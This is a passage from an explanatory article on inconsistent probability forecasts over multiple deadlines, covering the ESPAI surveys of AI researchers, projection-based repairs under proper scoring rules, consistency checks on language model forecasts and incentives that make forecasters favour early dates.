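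Another possibility is anchoring, in which the numbers in a question pull the answers toward them. A person asked when HLMI will be 90% likely may assume that it will become that likely at some point, and then look for a reasonable date. Someone asked about the next 10, 20 and 40 years can express doubt by giving low probabilities. This explanation is untested. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys all used the same probabilities and horizons, so they can't show whether answers would change if the horizons were, say, 20, 50 and 100 years.

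Respondents who give probabilities may also pay too little attention to the horizon, as in the cases described earlier. AI Impacts observes that the fixed-years curves are consistently a little flatter, which fits the narrow tasks, where the largest differences are at 90%. But flatness can't fully explain the HLMI answers. A curve that is too flat should start too high, yet the median probability of HLMI within ten years was only 10%, while the respondents asked for years reached 10% at five years.

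The people who answer in years may instead be making the error. The milestone should have an 80% chance of falling between their 10% and 90% dates, but psychologists have often found that people make such ranges too narrow. That would put the 90% date too early and make the fixed-years curve look flat by comparison. Nobody can tell from ESPAI alone which group's answers distort its beliefs, or whether both do.

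### Which framing is more accurate

AI Impacts says it doesn't know which framing is more reliable, so it gives them equal weight. Grace and colleagues cite two papers by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and his collaborators documenting differences between the formats, but found no clear guidance on which produces better forecasts. They also note that psychologists studying forecasting had used fixed years, while recent surveys about human-level AI had used fixed probabilities. The dates from those surveys are therefore best compared with the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI, not with its combined forecast.

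Outcomes could help settle the question. In February 2023 Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks, 10 of which it judged had been achieved. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The median forecasts scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer.

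This suggests that the dates were about right on average, but it doesn't compare the framings. Rethink Priorities scored only the answers given in years, because the earliest fixed-years deadline was still three years off. Its method was also rough, because it treated a task with a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 as having a 10% forecast for the years in between.

The ten-year deadline passed in mid-2026, so the forecasts from the two framings can now be compared with what happened. For composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, the median forecast for year ten was 50% in one framing and 27.5% in the other. The first has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the task was feasible by then, while the second has an error of 0.08 if it was still infeasible and 0.53 if it was feasible. Judging feasibility for each task isn't always easy, because the survey asked whether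 a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to, not whether any lab had done it.

Even if one framing clearly scored better on AI forecasts, the reason might be the pace of AI progress rather than the quality of the framing. When progress is faster than most people expected, the framing that produces earlier dates will tend to score better, even if the dates are earlier only because it makes people underestimate how long things take. Some progress has been much faster than expected. In the 2023 survey, the forecast was an even chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came three years later, in November 2026. A fair test would need forecasts in both formats on many unrelated subjects, including some where events came later than expected.

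## How inconsistent forecasts are detected and repaired

Violations are best caught while the forecaster is still answering. A survey can show all the deadlines on one page and display a warning whenever a later deadline gets a lower probability than an earlier one. The warning is needed because 7% of ESPAI's respondents gave decreasing probabilities even in questions that covered all three deadlines at once. It should catch nearly all such answers, but a hurried forecaster may simply raise the later number until the warning disappears.

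Other formats make a violation impossible. One is to ask for the probability that the event first happens in each interval and then add up the answers. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, divides the years up to 2050 in this way. (The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, chosen in 2000, each with a prize of $1 million.) At one point the market's probabilities were 31% for 2025–2029 and 33%, 18%, 10% and 9% for the four intervals after that, which add up to cumulative probabilities of 31%, 64%, 82%, 92% and 101%. Cumulative probabilities calculated this way can't fall, but they can exceed 100%, here probably because of rounding. The five intervals also don't cover the possibility that AI solves none of the problems by 2050, so such a question needs an option for "later or never".

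Organizers can also ask for a whole distribution of dates at once, because the cumulative curve of a distribution never falls. For example, on the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of 17 people for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) put 26.5% of the probability before 2030 and 7.3% after the start of 2070.

### Replacing a falling run with its average

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030, 20% by 2040 and 50% by 2050, and can't be asked to revise these answers. A standard repair is to find the closest coherent forecast, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Mathematicians call this a projection. Here it replaces 30% and 20% with their average, which gives 25%, 25% and 50%.

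Sometimes the average has to include earlier answers. If the answers had been 35%, 40% and 20%, averaging the last two would give 30%, which is still below the first answer of 35%. All three would then be replaced by their average, about 32%.

The repaired forecast has a better Brier score, summed over the three questions, whenever the event happens:

| When the event happens | Score of 30%, 20%, 50% | Score of 25%, 25%, 50% | Improvement |
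|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1.380 | 1.375 | 0.005 |
| 2031–2040 | 0.980 | 0.875 | 0.105 |
| 2041–2050 | 0.380 | 0.375 | 0.005 |
| Later or never | 0.380 | 0.375 | 0.005 |

The reason is geometric. The three probabilities can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, and the four possible outcomes are also points: (1, 1, 1) if the event happens by 2030, (0, 1, 1) if it happens in the 2030s, (0, 0, 1) if it happens in the 2040s and (0, 0, 0) if it happens later or never. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. A coherent forecast is an average of the four outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so the coherent forecasts fill the solid whose corners are those four points.

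The original forecast lies outside this solid, and the repaired forecast is the nearest point in it. Because the solid has no dents, all of it lies on or beyond the plane that passes through the repaired forecast at right angles to the line from the original. The lines from the repaired forecast to the original and to any corner therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to the corner is at least the sum of the squared lengths of these two lines. The improvement is therefore at least the squared distance between the two forecasts, which is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. It is exactly 0.005 for the three corners on the plane and larger for (0, 1, 1), which lies beyond it.

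*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a general version of this result for any finite set of related events and any proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe. The Brier score is proper. The absolute difference between the probability and the outcome is not, because someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.47 for saying 65%. For every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one that scores better in every possible outcome, while no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. This resembles the sure-loss argument but doesn't involve betting.

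Each scoring rule has its own measure of distance. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, the nearest coherent forecast gives the first two dates about 24.7% each instead of 25%. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures a forecast's incoherence by its distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

The guarantee covers the total score, not the score on each question, so it doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the 2030 forecast. If the event happens by 2030, the repair worsens the first answer's score from 0.49 to 0.56 and improves the second's by slightly more.

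The theorem also does not identify one coherent forecast as the right one. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 95% to one event and 55% to a second event that must happen if the first does. Changing the forecasts to 60% and 90%, respectively, would score better in every outcome. Changing both to their average, 75%, would also score better in every outcome, although the two replacements differ by 15 percentage points on each event.

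### When averaging is the wrong repair

Averaging makes sense if the forecaster understood the question but was slightly careless or unsure. It doesn't help if they misread it, like the ESPAI respondents who seem to have given a separate probability for each period. If one of them gave 50%, 30% and 20%, averaging would turn the answers into 33% for every deadline, although the respondent meant cumulative probabilities of 50%, 80% and 100%. The averaged answers would still score better than the original ones read as cumulative probabilities, but the respondent didn't mean them that way.

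Deleting the answers, as the ESPAI researchers did, avoids guessing what the respondent meant. It also discards information and may bias the results if people who misread questions hold different views about AI from those who don't. The same person's other answers can help choose between these repairs. If every set of the respondent's answers adds up to 100%, adding up the separate probabilities is better than averaging or deleting. If the organizers can still reach the respondent, they can ask what the answer meant.

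### Testing language models

Violations are easy to find in a language model's forecasts because researchers can ask it hundreds of related questions, each in a fresh conversation where it can't see its earlier answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 50 quantities that can change in only one direction, such as sports records. The models forecast each quantity for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040.

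The researchers measured how well the order of the forecasts matched the order of the years, on a scale from 0 (perfect order) to 1 (completely reversed). They counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations for 42% of the quantities and GPT-4 for 16%. The test was lenient, since swapping the forecasts for two neighboring years would score only 0.05. The score also did not account for the size of a fall. The models are now several generations old, and they forecast quantities, not probabilities.

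Paleka and colleagues tested probabilities with ten logical checks. One check, Consequence, covers any pair of events in which one implies the other, as meeting an earlier deadline implies meeting a later one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 27% of the pairs built from prediction-market questions and 18% of the pairs built from news articles.

The researchers measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a simulated market that started at the model's probabilities and adjusted its prices by a logarithmic rule. They set the threshold for failure at one cent in a market with a $1 subsidy. A fall from 30% to 20% guarantees a profit of about 1.3 cents, so it narrowly fails. A fall from 11% to 1% is also ten percentage points, but it guarantees 5.7 cents because the rule gives more weight to differences near zero.

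Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate. Across the models tested, the correlation between the trader's total profit and the Brier score was 0.62 for the market questions and 0.49 for the news questions. For the Consequence check alone, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.21. They were much stronger for a check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 and 0.71. Paleka and colleagues note that the relationship may exist partly because better models are better at both tasks. Consistency is also easy to achieve without forecasting skill, since a model that answers 50% to everything will never give a later deadline a lower probability.

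The trader's best prices form a coherent forecast, so the same calculation can repair a model's answers. It gives the 24.7% mentioned above for answers of 30% and 20%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repaired each answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by comparing it with the model's answers to related questions. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

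Even on the same check, repairing answers one at a time may leave them inconsistent. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of one question, reconciling the first with the second gives about 55%, while reconciling the second with the third gives about 65%. The earlier study of GPT-4 found a similar problem when it changed the prompt. Telling the model to consider each question together with its opposite cut strong violations between the two from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations between different wordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

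### Why projection adds little accuracy

Yuan and colleagues tested repair on a much stronger forecaster, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. They took 1,587 questions, released between May and July 2026, from the public benchmark ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The chains could involve any kind of nesting, so the results aren't specific to deadlines.

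GPT-5.1 answered each question separately. Its probabilities fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points between neighboring questions in a chain, counting pairs in the right order as zero. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts in a group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each, and produce new ones. Training rewarded accuracy and consistency and penalized large departures from the original forecasts.

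The table compares this method with variants of it and with simpler repairs. Negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Violations along chains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |
| Shown ten forecasts of one question, not related questions | −8.9% | −50% |
| Not shown the reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
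| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Projection removed every violation but lowered the Brier score only from 0.152 to 0.147. The theorem from Predd and colleagues guarantees a better total score across a group of related questions, whereas Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each group. They didn't know the outcomes of most of the others.

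The guaranteed improvement is also tiny when violations are small. Closing a gap of two percentage points by moving each forecast one point guarantees an improvement of just 0.0002 in their combined score.

Projection also doesn't identify which forecast is wrong. Yuan and colleagues imagine a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and projection makes it less accurate. In the test, projection treated GPT-5.1's forecasts on the original questions and on their opposites as equally reliable, although the model was less accurate on the opposites (Brier score 0.176) than on the originals (0.152).

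Yuan and colleagues argue that the solution is to use the reasoning behind each forecast. The table supports them, since the trained model lost most of its advantage without that reasoning, but it gives less support to the idea that consistency itself improves accuracy. The model was just as accurate without a reward for consistency, and nearly as accurate without seeing the related questions. Those parts of the method mostly made the forecasts more consistent.

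### A coherent forecast that scored badly

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts about the future of AI. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered questions that included the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by several dates (LEAP, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% by 2040, and a summary by Bazir gives 20% by 2030. These forecasts are coherent and imply a hazard of 50% (40/80) for the 2030s.

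It happened about a year later, in September 2026, when an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions rumors about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied. The proof would probably count for the panel's question even if people had contributed much of it, because the question required only substantial help from AI.

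The panel's two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which total 0.80. Someone who had given 70% by 2030 and 65% by 2040 would have broken the rule but scored a total of 0.21. Repairing that forecast would have improved its score by only about 0.001. One event can't show that 20% was unreasonable, since events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. But the difference between 0.80 and 0.21 shows that a forecast's score may depend very little on its coherence.

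### Scoring that rewards early dates

Even a proper scoring rule can encourage dishonest forecasts if the reward comes at the wrong time. Suppose a question asks whether a dam will collapse by 2040. If it collapses in 2030, the organizers can score the forecast immediately, but they can't confirm a "no" until the end of 2040. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that forecasters who prefer earlier rewards then do best by overstating the probability. If p is the forecaster's real probability, q is the part of it that would be settled early, and an early reward is worth 1 + r times a late one, the best answer under the Brier score is

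(p + qr) / (1 + qr)

The engineer from the first section believes the dam has a 30% chance of collapsing by 2040, including a 10% chance by 2030. If a reward in 2030 is worth 1.5 times the same reward in 2040 (a discount of about 4% a year), the engineer should say 33%.

Discounting also distorts forecasts that give a whole distribution of dates. If an event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, the honest probability for the first ten is 50%. A forecaster who discounts rewards at 5% a year would do best to report 62%. The distorted cumulative curve never falls, so a test of temporal coherence can't detect the distortion.

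Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after each question is settled. They compared 775 questions with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 that could be settled early only by a "yes". When forecasters gave a 25% probability, the event happened 23.2% of the time for fixed dates but only 17.1% of the time for questions that could settle early. The difference remained when the researchers compared forecasts by the same person and adjusted for topic. In those comparisons, 202 forecasters gave an average probability of 79% to events that could settle early and happened 70% of the time. Their forecasts for equally likely events with fixed dates were about right.

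Impatience may not be the whole explanation. By the formula above, raising a forecast from 70% to 79% would require early points to be worth at least 60% more than late ones, yet half of the forecasts covered less than four months. People may also honestly overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Hoga and Lehmann consider this bias unlikely because forecasts were too low when the question asked whether something would *not* happen, but people who overestimate change would also give low forecasts on such questions.

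One proposed remedy is to score every forecast on a date set in advance, even if the event happens earlier. With several deadlines, this means waiting until 2030 to score the 2030 forecast and until 2040 to score the 2040 forecast. Forecasters then have no reason to favor early dates, but they also have little reason to think hard today about a question that won't earn them a reward until 2040.
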